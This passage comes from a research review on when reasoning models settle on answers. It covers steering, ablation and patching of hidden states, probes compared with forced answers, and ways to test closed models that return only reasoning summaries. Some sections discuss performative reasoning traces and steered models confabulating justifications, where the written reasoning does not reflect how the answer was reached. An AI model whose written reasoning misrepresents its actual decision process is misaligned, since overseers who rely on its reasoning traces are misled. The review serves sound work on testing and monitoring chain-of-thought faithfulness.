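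The direction therefore affects the answer, but the pushes were large. By the paper's formula, α = 1 would move the average "no" state onto the average "yes" state. The smallest push was α = 2, the largest planned was α = 20, and each was repeated at every token. At high strengths, many replies became impossible to parse, and the flip rates exclude them.

The models often produced reasons for the new answer. When steered towards "yes", Qwen 2.5 1.5B called "telling on people" appropriate because it was another name for whistleblowing. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, where the conclusion follows from a false premise. They call it non-entailment when the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, Gemma 2 2B correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

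They argue that confabulation shows the models could still reason, since inventing a suitable premise takes some skill. But incoherent replies, which had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, were more common. In a random sample of 200 steered replies, GPT-5-mini labelled 108 as incoherent, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. The sample mixes weak and strong steering, and incoherence increased with strength, so weak steering may better show how a model defends an answer.

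The steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so it could have changed "yes" to "no" at the last moment without affecting any earlier decision. Non-entailment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the answer can bypass the written reasoning altogether. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest stopping the steering before the final-answer phrase, which they did not try.

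### Reasoning models

The result was much weaker on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering changed only slightly more answers than a random vector did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend less on an early answer and more on what they write. Alternatively, the steering method may not suit this model, which sends each token through only part of its network.

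Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments for that reason. They had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the first word of reasoning, their probes predicted with an AUROC above 0.9 whether the model would call an external tool. These early predictions matched those at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time, so some decisions may have changed during the reasoning.

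At the highest strength, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. As a stricter control than a random vector, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a true-versus-false direction from an unrelated logic task, with similar activation norms, and it changed no decisions. So the effect depends on the tool-call direction, not just on steering along any meaningful direction.

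In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

Steering worked better when Qwen3-4B reasoned first. The strongest steering towards calling a tool changed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without on one benchmark, and 53% and 27% on the other. The researchers applied the vector at every token, so a model that wrote a long trace was steered many more times, and the difference doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning makes a model easier to sway.

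### Removing the direction for the correct answer

Li, Yang and colleagues used ablation to check a different readout in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026). They applied the model's output layer to hidden states partway through the network, a technique called the logit lens, and recorded the probability of the correct answer's token. They counted the model as committed when this probability was 0.3 or above.

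This readout tracks the correct answer, which may not be the model's answer. If the model were already committed to C in the coat trace, the readout would still track B, the correct answer, and show no commitment. The readout can also detect a word the model is about to write. In one maths trace, the probability of "16" was still zero after the step that derived it and jumped to one at the sentence that stated it as the answer.

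The ablation covered two Qwen2.5 models and the R1 distills of the same sizes, 7B and 32B, on three benchmarks and at four layers. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 55% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The highest figure came from the 32B distill on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with made-up words, while no setting on GPQA-Diamond exceeded 10%. Li and colleagues used 60 questions per setting for the 7B models and 20 for the 32B models, so the 55% is 11 answers out of 20, with a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 74%.

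They subtracted α(h·d)d from the hidden state h, with α set to 1, 3, 5 or 10, and reported whichever value changed the answer's probability most. Values above 1 do more than remove the direction, because they reverse the sign of the hidden state's component along d. If that component is 4, it becomes 0 at α = 1, as in ordinary ablation, but −8 at α = 3 and −36 at α = 10, which is a strong push away from the correct answer.

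The output layer also uses the vector d to score the answer's token, so subtracting d makes that word harder for the model to write, whether or not the model has chosen it. Some outputs at the layer that gave the 55% result fit this explanation. One reply collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer, and another kept its sentence structure but wrote "wumpu" for "wumpus". If a model chose the right answer but couldn't spell it, its answer would still count as changed. On a different puzzle, ablation in the 7B distill turned a wrong answer into a right one, which is harder to explain as a spelling failure.

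Li and colleagues also cut traces short at steps where the readout had stopped changing. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step of the same trace, and they conclude that much of the later text isn't needed. But the correct answer usually already has a high probability at the steps selected this way, so some of this advantage comes from how the steps were chosen.

### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

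Patching can test more directly whether a hidden state holds what a forced answer needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer each question twice, once with reasoning and once when told to give only the answer. They copied hidden states from the reasoning, one at a time, into the last token of the answer-only prompt at the same layer. They did this for 9,120 questions in 25 tasks.

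On average, 17% of the copied states led Llama to the correct answer, and 28% led Qwen to the correct answer. With the answer-only prompt and no patch, Llama was right 46% of the time and Qwen 52%. Copying in a state therefore lowered average accuracy, although the states came from the model's own reasoning about the same question.

Mehrafarin and Konstas then averaged the states that worked for a question, subtracted half the average of those that didn't, and turned the answer-only state to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, higher than the 69% and 77% they reached with full reasoning.

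These gains depend on knowing the correct answer, which the researchers used to sort the states before testing each direction on the question it came from. With about 200 states to choose from per question, some will lead to the right answer by luck, especially on yes-or-no questions. A direction averaged over a whole task gave no improvement, and neither did directions that a separate model predicted from the prompt. The result shows that a suitable direction exists for most questions, but not that the model would have used it.

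A successful patch may restart the reasoning instead of supplying an answer, as in the earlier patching study by Mehrafarin and colleagues. On GSM8K, Llama wrote about 39 tokens of working after the change of direction, compared with 3 on simple true-or-false expressions. In the earlier study, patching in states from the first quarter of Llama's reasoning worked 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for states from the last quarter. If the states carried a finished answer, the later ones should have worked better. States from verbs worked about twice as often as states from the results of calculations (41.8% against 19.2%).

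When patching is used to study why probes and forced answers disagree, a patch should count as successful if it makes the model give the trace's own final answer, even if that answer is wrong. Traces that end on a wrong answer would be the most useful, because a patch that led the model to solve the problem again would often produce a different answer.

### Influence without a decision

A direction can affect the answer by changing how plausible the model rates an option. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* (2026) locates such a signal at the end of each answer option, where models from three families encode an estimate of how correct that option is. Steering with this signal made the models write reasoning in support of the chosen option, though this kind of reasoning was less common on step-by-step maths. An attention probe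 could therefore detect a signal that influences the answer even though the model has not yet started working out the problem.

Cox and colleagues interpret their own direction similarly. When they translated it into words, the top words tended to be general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels. They conclude that the direction is relevant to the answer and has a causal effect, but leave open whether steering changes a decision the model had already made.

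A push can also create a preference that wasn't there. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily interventions produce states a model would never reach by itself. Suppose the model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) connects these normally inactive pathways to fact editing, where changing a model's weights can change a fact it outputs whether or not those weights stored the fact.

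*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted silent pathways in four language models to test whether interventions would find them. When an intervention was trained to change which pronoun the model chose, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mostly on the easier-to-detect planted pathways. Without planted pathways, the test found almost no such successes in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes on a grammar task when the search excluded the directions most likely to be genuine. Averaged directions like those of Cox and colleagues aren't trained to change the output, so they should be less prone to this problem, but adding large multiples of them can still push hidden states outside their natural range.

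Failed interventions are inconclusive too. Han and colleagues' steering, for example, changed no answers, even when the model was about to state its answer. A fairer test would start from prefixes where the probe and the forced answer disagree, and patch in hidden states the model produced in another trace of the same question that reached a different answer. The patch would have to cover all the tokens the attention probe weights heavily, or the model could recover its original answer from the unchanged ones. If free continuations then switched to the other trace's answer while the forced answer stayed the same, the probe would be detecting information that the model uses but the answer-forcing suffix fails to elicit.

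## Closed models that return only a summary of their reasoning

Patching requires a model's hidden states, and forcing an answer partway through a trace requires the raw text. Outside researchers get neither from closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google). They can get a summarised trace, an encrypted copy of the reasoning and a count of the tokens they paid for.

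### What the interfaces return in late 2026

The table below combines OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's guide to thinking in Gemini. The guides are undated but, judging by the models they cover, are from the last few months of 2026.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Summarised trace | On request | On request | On request |
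| Encrypted reasoning | Returned | Returned | Returned |
| Control over reasoning | Effort levels | Effort levels | Low, medium or high |
| Request for no reasoning | Rejected | Rejected | No such level |

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026 and a more capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 13 October. Gemini 4 Argon has its own guide and may have different settings.

A separate model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.2 and several other models might refuse if asked to repeat their raw reasoning in the reply.

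The encrypted copy lets a model continue its earlier reasoning in a later request. A tester can send it back but can't read it, shorten it or add a forcing suffix to it. Anthropic's server ignores any text typed into a thinking block that came back empty. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI discards the reasoning if anyone edits the conversation that came before it.

Testers can't write the start of an answer and have recent Claude or Gemini models complete it, a technique called prefilling. Anthropic rejects prefilled answers on Claude 4.6 and later. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove them, and Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* warns that they cause an error on that model. OpenAI's example of a replayed conversation ends with a user message, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would continue a partial answer. Prefilling would be of limited use anyway, because it starts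 the answer, not the reasoning. Earlier Claude models accept it only with thinking off, so on those models it forces an answer before any reasoning.

These restrictions also prevent researchers from cutting the reasoning at a chosen point and letting the model continue freely from there. Even the tests that Wang and Zhu call "black-box" need the raw text of the reasoning before the cut.

Closed models also provide few token probabilities. According to Pydantic, the maker of a software library for calling these models, Gemini's are available only through Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, and only for responses that arrive in one piece. The field for them in OpenAI's sample response is empty, and Anthropic's sample responses have no such field. Even a full set of probabilities for the visible answer would come too late to measure when the model was ready to answer, because it writes that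 answer after it has finished reasoning. A tester therefore couldn't compute a confidence like DEER's partway through the trace.

### Pasting a cut summary into a new prompt

In the substitute that looks most like forced answering, the tester cuts the summary after some paragraph, pastes the first part into a new prompt with the question, and asks for the answer.

Giving a closed model part of its reasoning summary and asking for an answer doesn't interrupt the original computation, which ended before the tester cut the summary short. The model reads the partial summary as ordinary input and computes new hidden states from it. The test therefore measures how well a reader can answer from the question and the partial summary. It is closer to the text monitor of Boppana and colleagues than to their forced answers, although that monitor read the raw reasoning trace.

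A model that reads the summary can also solve the problem itself, without relying on the summary. OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The first of its four sentences gives Paris, and the rest are mostly about how to word the reply. A model shown only the first sentence would answer Paris, but it would do the same with no summary. The tester therefore needs to ask the question without the summary as well, at the same settings, and count only the improvement over that baseline. Giving the cut summary to a different model of similar ability also helps. If that model improves just as much, the test has probably measured what is in the text and is weak evidence about the model that wrote the trace.

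The wording of the request affects the answer, as with any forced answer. The model may also copy an answer from the summary, which can be little more than a list of results. Garcia's models often repeated the last answer stated in a worked solution.

### Where a cut in the summary falls in the raw trace

In this invented example, a model writes a 4,000-token trace on a four-option question and ends on B. A second model reads the whole trace and summarises it in five paragraphs. The tester collects an answer from the summary after each paragraph. The table shows each of these answers beside the one that forcing would produce from the raw trace at the same point.

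| Paragraph | Raw tokens it covers | What the raw trace does | Forced answer from the raw prefix | Answer from the pasted summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–100 | Restates the question | A | A |
| 2 | 100–400 | Chooses a method | A | B |
| 3 | 400–2,800 | Reaches C at token 1,200, rejects it at 1,800 and reaches B at 2,800 | B | B |
| 4 | 2,800–3,200 | Checks a step | B | B |
| 5 | 3,200–4,000 | Checks the other options and concludes | B | B |

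The model doesn't reach B until 70% of the way through the raw trace, but the pasted summary first produces B after two of its five paragraphs, which looks like readiness at 40%. Those two paragraphs cover only the first 400 tokens, or 10%, of the raw trace, while the third covers 2,400. Without the raw trace, the tester can't match positions in the summary to positions in the trace.

B appears too early in the summary because the summariser had already processed the end of the reasoning. It might describe the chosen method as "working through the cases, which leads to B", although the model had not yet worked through any of them. A reader of that sentence gets the right answer from reasoning that came later.

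The summary also hides the model's change of mind. Forcing an early answer between tokens 1,200 and 1,800 would probably produce C. If the third paragraph reports only that the cases give B, the model appears to have gone straight to its answer. A study of such summaries would undercount reversals and could mistake real reasoning for performative reasoning. Even if the summary mentioned C, the whole episode would fall between two paragraph breaks.

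Saving the summary as it arrives would help with the early leak. Google returns a single final summary by default, but sends rolling summaries during generation if the developer requests streaming. Anthropic can stream its summaries too. A paragraph that has already arrived can't depend on reasoning the model has yet to do. But its first sentence can still reveal how the reasoning it summarizes ends, so the tester should cut only between pieces of the stream.

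Arrival times could also show roughly where each summary paragraph falls in the raw trace. If the reasoning takes 80 seconds and the third paragraph arrives after 56, the reasoning it summarises ends about 70% of the way through the trace. This assumes that the model generates tokens at a steady speed and that the summariser adds no delay. An outsider can't check either assumption, but a researcher could measure the error on an open model, where the raw trace is available.

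Some responses have no summary to cut. Google's *Gemini thinking*, written for the earlier Gemini 3 models, says that a simple request may not involve enough reasoning to produce one. Users in an OpenAI forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, report empty summaries with GPT-5.2 and older models. Dropping these responses would remove many of the easiest questions and make average readiness look later than it is, as with the filter Scalena and colleagues used. This error is in the opposite direction from the one in the example.

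### Lowering the effort setting

A tester can also ask the same question at several effort levels and see at which level the answer changes. This measures how the answer depends on the amount of reasoning when the model runs at the lower setting from the start. It doesn't show what a longer trace contained after the same number of tokens.

One reason for the difference, according to Anthropic's guide, is that the effort level becomes part of the prompt, so a model at low effort receives a different input and may take a different approach from its first token. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* adds that Claude decides whether to think and how much.

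Suppose a model answers B in 18 of 20 low-effort runs, which average 600 tokens, and in 19 of 20 high-effort runs, which average 4,000. Short reasoning is usually enough for this question, and it costs less. But the longer runs may have spent their first 1,200 tokens reaching C, as in the example above, so a forced answer at token 600 could be wrong in most of them.

Repeated runs are necessary because the tester can't turn off the randomness. Starting with its 21 October 2026 API version, Anthropic rejects any request that sets the usual sampling parameters, for every model. Google deprecated the same parameters on 21 July, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values for them. The tester should also record how many tokens each run used, because current models adjust their reasoning to the question at every level.

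Older models such as Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 accept a thinking budget in tokens. This is closer to cutting off the reasoning at a fixed length, but the model still receives the budget before it starts reasoning. Google warns that Gemini may go over or under the budget, and since 18 September 2026 it has limited Gemini 2.5 to people who had already used it.

A hard limit on output doesn't force an answer either. If GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the limit while it is still reasoning, OpenAI returns an incomplete response, sometimes with no visible text. The tester learns only that the trace was longer than the limit, which they could also learn from the token count of a complete run.

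### Asking for an answer without reasoning

Turning reasoning off can at best substitute for a forced early answer at one cut point, the start of the trace. Some closed models allow this. GPT-5.5 has a "none" setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lets users disable thinking at effort levels up to "high". GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 reject requests to turn reasoning off.

A model may still reason in its reply when its reasoning mode is turned off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in six models, including the closed models GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They used GPT-5.5 to label whether the text before each answer contained a step of inference, rather than just a restatement or a phrase such as "The answer is". Five human annotators agreed with its labels 98.8% of the time on average.

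With reasoning off, or at its lowest setting for Gemini, 5% of replies to yes-or-no questions contained a visible inference. The share was 46% for multiple-choice questions and 99.7% for open-ended ones, all of which were maths problems. Telling the models to give the final answer without any reasoning lowered the shares to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. So even with this instruction, most answers to the open-ended maths problems came after some written reasoning. In the five models that could turn reasoning off fully, the instruction also lowered accuracy on these problems by about 15 percentage points.

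Discarding the replies that contain working also leaves a selected sample, because a model may be more likely to give only an answer when it can answer from memory. On multiple-choice questions, for example, all four open models in the study gave answer-only replies least often in science and maths subjects.

On those open models, Lei and colleagues also started the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, which is a forced answer at the start of the trace. They counted only the answer in that first box. The table gives average accuracy for the four models, with reasoning off throughout. (The middle column follows from the differences they report.)

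| Questions | No further instruction | Told to answer directly | Answer already begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple-choice | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

A researcher who can only ask for a direct answer would get a very different result from one who can force it. On open-ended questions, the difference is 39 points, and much of it presumably comes from working that the model writes despite being told to answer directly. That can't explain the 9-point difference on yes-or-no questions, where models given this instruction almost never wrote any working. The prefilled text itself seems to make those answers worse. Some of the loss may be due to formatting, since some models left the box empty or didn't close it.

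Changing the question format can make answer-only replies more common, but it also changes the task. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of numerical multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off. When the model only had to judge whether a proposed answer was right, the share of answer-only replies rose from 10.5% to 62.5%. When the questions had no options, the share fell to zero. Accuracy was 78.9% on the yes-or-no version and 77.8% on the original, but guessing would get half the yes-or-no questions right. Checking a proposed answer is different from producing one, so a correct "yes" doesn't show that the model had the answer ready.

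A closed model may use hidden reasoning even when its reply contains only an answer. Lei and colleagues ran Gemini-3-Flash at its "minimal" level, which Google warns doesn't guarantee that thinking is off, and they measured only the text they could see. OpenAI and Google both report the number of hidden reasoning tokens, so a tester can exclude any reply where the count isn't zero. A count of zero rules out a hidden written trace, but the model can still do part of the calculation in its layers as it reads the question and writes the answer. Lei and colleagues make no claim about this unwritten reasoning, and neither a summary nor a token count would show it.

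### Tool calls as cut points

A tester could use tool calls to continue a closed model's original reasoning. When a model calls a tool, such as a calculator, it pauses until the developer sends back the result along with the encrypted reasoning, then continues from where it stopped. The tester could provide a tool that only saves a note and treat each call as a cut point. Sending the same history and tool result eight times would produce eight continuations from the same hidden reasoning, much like Wang and Zhu's free continuations.

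The tester could also add "Give your final answer now" to the tool result. This would be closer to forcing an early answer than pasting in a summary is, because the model would still have its original reasoning. But the model could reason further before it answered, and the tester can't prevent that with either GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The token count would at least include any extra reasoning.

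The main weakness is that the model chooses when to call the tool. It will probably call it after finishing a step, so the test would miss the half-finished calculations where forced answers and probes are most likely to disagree. Having the tool might also change how the model works through the problem. OpenAI's mid-turn steering feature lets users send instructions while a response is running, which might allow a tester to choose the moment. It could replace forced answering only if the instruction reaches the model in the middle of its reasoning, rather than at the next pause.

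## Using open models to calibrate tests on closed ones

Researchers need an open model to measure how often the tests available on closed models, such as pasting a cut summary into a new prompt, give a wrong result. On an open model, they can run the same tests alongside a probe, forced answers and free continuations, and count the errors. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) takes a similar approach to a related problem, checking a substitute for hidden reasoning traces on two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, before using it on closed ones.

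### Every method on the same prefixes

A calibration study on one open model could have six steps.

1. Run the model to completion on several hundred questions, in more than one answer format, and store each trace with its final answer.
2. Divide the questions into a training set and a test set, and train the probe on the training set only.
3. Cut every test trace at the same points, for example after each tenth of its tokens.
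4. At each cut, read the probe, force an answer with four or five different suffixes, and sample 16 free continuations.
5. Sample 16 fresh attempts at each question, with no prefix.
6. Have another model summarise each trace, cut the summaries at the matching places, and run the tests that a closed interface would allow.

The split in step 2 has to keep all of a question's prefixes together, because neighbouring prefixes share most of their text. Splitting the questions also guards against rules that succeed by luck. Mo and colleagues searched 3,520 agreement rules for stopping early, and 478 passed at least one of their acceptance tests on the training questions, but none did on the separate selection questions.

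For the suffixes in step 4, *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a useful design. It samples several continuations of the same prefix with and without a short added cue, then takes the difference. This separates the effect of the cue from differences between prefixes.

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) samples 16 continuations at each of nine cuts and records the share that end on the trace's own answer. A calibration study should also compare continuations with the trace's own answer, since a model can settle on a wrong one. If the true share is one half, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points with 16 continuations and 17.7 with eight, so even 16 can produce a false jump between two cuts. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that, with enough samples, the answer distribution changes smoothly at almost all positions and suddenly at only a few. If a jump disappears at the next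 cut, researchers should therefore draw more samples before interpreting it.

Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute. Qwen3-32B's thinking-mode traces on MATH-500 average 2,878 tokens, so 16 continuations from each of nine cuts would take about 207,000 tokens per question, or 104 million for the whole benchmark. A mid-sized model is more practical to start with than R1.

The artificial summaries in step 6 should resemble the real ones. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) shows that this is possible, at least on the surface. Its artificial summaries of R1's traces match the real summaries from the closed model GPT-5.4 mini in median length and main stylistic features. The real summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens and were typically about a quarter as long as the reasoning.

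Matching length and style doesn't ensure that the two kinds of summary reveal the answer equally early. The researcher should therefore make two versions, one written with access to the whole trace and one in which each paragraph is written from only the text so far. If the first two paragraphs lead to the final answer in 60% of cases in the whole-trace version and 35% in the other, most of the difference comes from later reasoning. The tests should also include the question with no summary, and lower effort levels if the model has them.

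### Choosing a reference

To count the errors of a closed-interface test, the researcher needs to know at which prefixes the model already had its answer. The probe is the obvious reference because it reads the hidden states directly, but its results depend on how it was built.

*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several probes on two small models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text. The probes had to pick the model's final answer from four candidates. On the same hidden states from the GPT-2 version, a linear probe was right 53.4% of the time, an attention probe 65.4%, and a small transformer that compares the states with each candidate 76.1%. For the same model, a study that used the linear probe as its reference would therefore find fewer ready prefixes than one that used the transformer.

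On text reasoning, Han and colleagues found that even the ranking of the final answer and the next mention changed between experiments that differed in model, task and probe. Probes can also miss information that affects the output. Subhnil and colleagues cite a study by Nadaf in which vectors steered the output in 5 of 72 task-model combinations where three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had all failed to find the answer. A probe trained on forced answers, like Scalena and colleagues' probe, would favour any closed-interface test that resembles forcing.

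Errors in the reference probe make an accurate black-box test look inaccurate. Suppose 700 of 1,000 prefixes are ready, and the black-box test classifies all 1,000 correctly. The probe in this example misses a fifth of the ready prefixes but never calls an unready one ready, so it counts 560 as ready and 440 as not ready. The black-box test calls 140 of those 440 ready, so it appears to have a false-positive rate of 32%, although the probe made all 140 errors.

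Free continuations show which answer a trace leads to, but the model may do the remaining reasoning after the cut. In an extreme case from *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), Olmo 3.1 32B solved 28.3% of AIME 2025 problems with no reasoning trace when it could write freely, and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.3%. Both scored zero when they had to complete a fixed answer phrase. The paper therefore prefers the fixed phrase for measuring what a trace contributes, although that brings back the effects of the suffix.

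The fresh attempts in step 5 help separate these cases. If 15 of 16 continuations end on B and so do 15 of 16 fresh attempts, the agreement is mostly due to the question. If only 6 of the 16 fresh attempts end on B, the prefix has made B more likely, although the model may still have had reasoning left to do.

A calibration study should therefore use two separate labels. It could call a prefix "settled" if at least 14 of 16 continuations agree, and "decodable" if the probe gives the final answer a probability of at least 0.9. It should calculate the black-box test's error rates separately for each label and include prefixes on which the labels disagree. Leaving those out would be simpler, but it would remove the difficult cases and make the test look more accurate than it is.

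### Correcting the observed rate

Suppose the black-box test returns "ready" when the answer from a pasted summary matches the final answer in at least six of eight runs. Its sensitivity is the share of ready prefixes for which it returns "ready". Its specificity is the share of unready prefixes for which it returns "not ready". If θ is the true share of ready prefixes at a cut point, the test will return "ready" at the rate

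observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction for language models that grade answers and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Take a test with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9, both measured on an open model. On a closed model, it returns "ready" for 38% of prefixes. The corrected rate is (0.38 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.4, or 70%. The counts for 1,000 prefixes show why it is so much higher:

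| | Test returns "ready" | Test returns "not ready" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| Not ready | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

If the sensitivity on the closed model is 0.7, the same 38% positive rate implies a true rate of 0.28 / 0.6, or about 47%. The closed model's data can't show which estimate is right, because each one, combined with its error rates, predicts the same 380 positive results.

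The data can sometimes show that the error rates are wrong. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9, the long-run observed rate must lie between 10% and 50%. If a closed model had an observed rate of 60% on a large sample, its corrected rate would be 125%, which is impossible. But an observed rate inside the range does not confirm that the error rates are right.

The correction also estimates only what share of prefixes are ready, not which ones. It needs separate error rates for each cut point, since a test may easily detect readiness near the end of a trace but miss it near the start.

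Small calibration sets add a lot of uncertainty. If the researcher estimates a sensitivity of 0.5 from 48 ready prefixes, the 95% interval is about 0.36 to 0.64. With specificity fixed at 0.9, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 52% to over 100%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), which applies the same correction to automatic scoring, also concludes that 48 calibration cases per condition are too few for a precise result. It adds that a larger sample would narrow the interval, but the correction would still assume that the error rates also hold for the target.

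### Whether error rates carry over

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on language models that grade other models' answers. Fiedler measured J, the denominator of the correction, which equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for an uninformative one. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.094 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.382 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On maths, the values were closer, at 0.397 and 0.516.

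A small J makes any mismatch worse, because the correction divides by J. At a J of 0.4, an error of 1 point in the observed rate becomes 2.5 points in the corrected rate. In the case study, one comparison that used a single set of error rates for both models gave a clearly negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the figures from the shared correction were further from the truth than the uncorrected ones. Fiedler recommends measuring J on each model, but that isn't possible here because a closed model provides no access to the references needed, either hidden states or free continuations from a chosen cut point.

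Published results suggest that error rates for readiness tests vary just as much. No one appears to have measured them for pasted summaries, but Wang and Zhu's figures give a rough idea for forced answers. On Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, forcing failed on 59% of the problems that free continuations could recover, a sensitivity of 0.41 at the 10% cut. Wang and Zhu also report that 9% to 16% of forced answers were correct on problems the model had failed in all four full runs. If those prefixes count as unready, the specificity is between 0.84 and 0.91.

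For the other models, dividing forced accuracy by free accuracy gives an approximate upper limit on sensitivity at the same cut:

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B, non-thinking | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.24 | 0.23 |

At a specificity of 0.9, an observed rate of 38% would become 54% with the highest of these values and an impossible 215% with the lowest. The GPQA-Diamond ratios include some lucky guesses, and GPT-OSS's may be low because of formatting, but a closed model could have formatting problems too.

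Whether the probe or the forced answer did better depended on the model's size and the benchmark. The position of the commitment boundary depended on the model family. Starting the answer for the model did far more harm on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no ones. Sarfati and colleagues tested only one forecaster, and even its forced answers matched its free answers more closely on some question sets than on others.

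Some evidence suggests that stopping rules transfer between models. Mo and colleagues set their rules using two models, then tried them unchanged on two new ones, R1's 32B distill and a distill based on Llama. The trade-off between accuracy and tokens saved was similar, and DEER, the confidence-based rule, again passed its tests. But both new models, and one of the original two, were trained on text from R1. Results on a closed model from another company may differ more.

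Wang and Zhu also tested whether a stopping threshold carries over between benchmarks. They set the threshold at the smallest share of correct continuations that kept accuracy up and false positives low. On MATH-500, four of five models needed all eight continuations to be correct, while the thresholds on GPQA-Diamond were mostly lower. They conclude that each benchmark needs its own calibration, but the small calibration set may explain part of the difference between benchmarks. GPT-OSS's threshold on GPQA-Diamond was five out of eight with the original split of the questions, but eight out of eight in 75 of 100 random splits.

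### Leaving one model out

A researcher can practice the step from open to closed models by treating an open model as if it were closed. For example, after running the calibration study on six open models from at least three families, the researcher sets one aside and estimates the test's error rates from the other five. They then use only black-box data from the sixth model to predict the share of its prefixes that a probe will classify as ready at each cut. They train the probe on the sixth model only after recording this prediction, then compare the two results. They repeat the process, leaving out each model in turn.

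The researcher must also fix the probe's design and training settings in advance. These settings greatly affected the R1 probes of Boppana and colleagues, so someone who chose them afterwards could probably find a probe that agreed with the prediction.

The prediction has to beat a simple baseline, the average of the other five models' readiness curves. If all six models are between 60% and 70% ready at the midpoint of the trace, a guess of 65% will be within 5 points for each of them without any black-box data. A harder version of the test leaves out a whole model family, because predicting one Qwen model from three others is weak evidence that the method would work on a model from a different developer.

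Success should be counted by model rather than by prefix. Even if the six models were a random sample of all models and the true rate fell inside the predicted interval for every one, the 95% lower limit on the method's success rate would be only about 61%. The six include no closed models, which may be larger than any model in the rehearsal and whose summarisers are unknown. Before applying the correction, the researcher should at least check that the closed model's black-box results, including its accuracy without a summary, fall within the range of the open ones.

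Wang and colleagues show that transfer is easier with some data from the new model. They adapted a reader trained on one of their two models to the other using 100 to 300 labelled questions, and it did better than probes trained from scratch on the same labels. But this required hidden states from the second model, which the rehearsal has to work without.

### The claimed lag of 5 to 15 points

Wang and Zhu write that behavioural tests lag behind probes by 5 to 15 percentage points of the trace. If that held generally, researchers might not need open models for calibration. They could find when a closed model's answer became recoverable by a behavioural test and subtract about 10 points to estimate when a probe would have found it.

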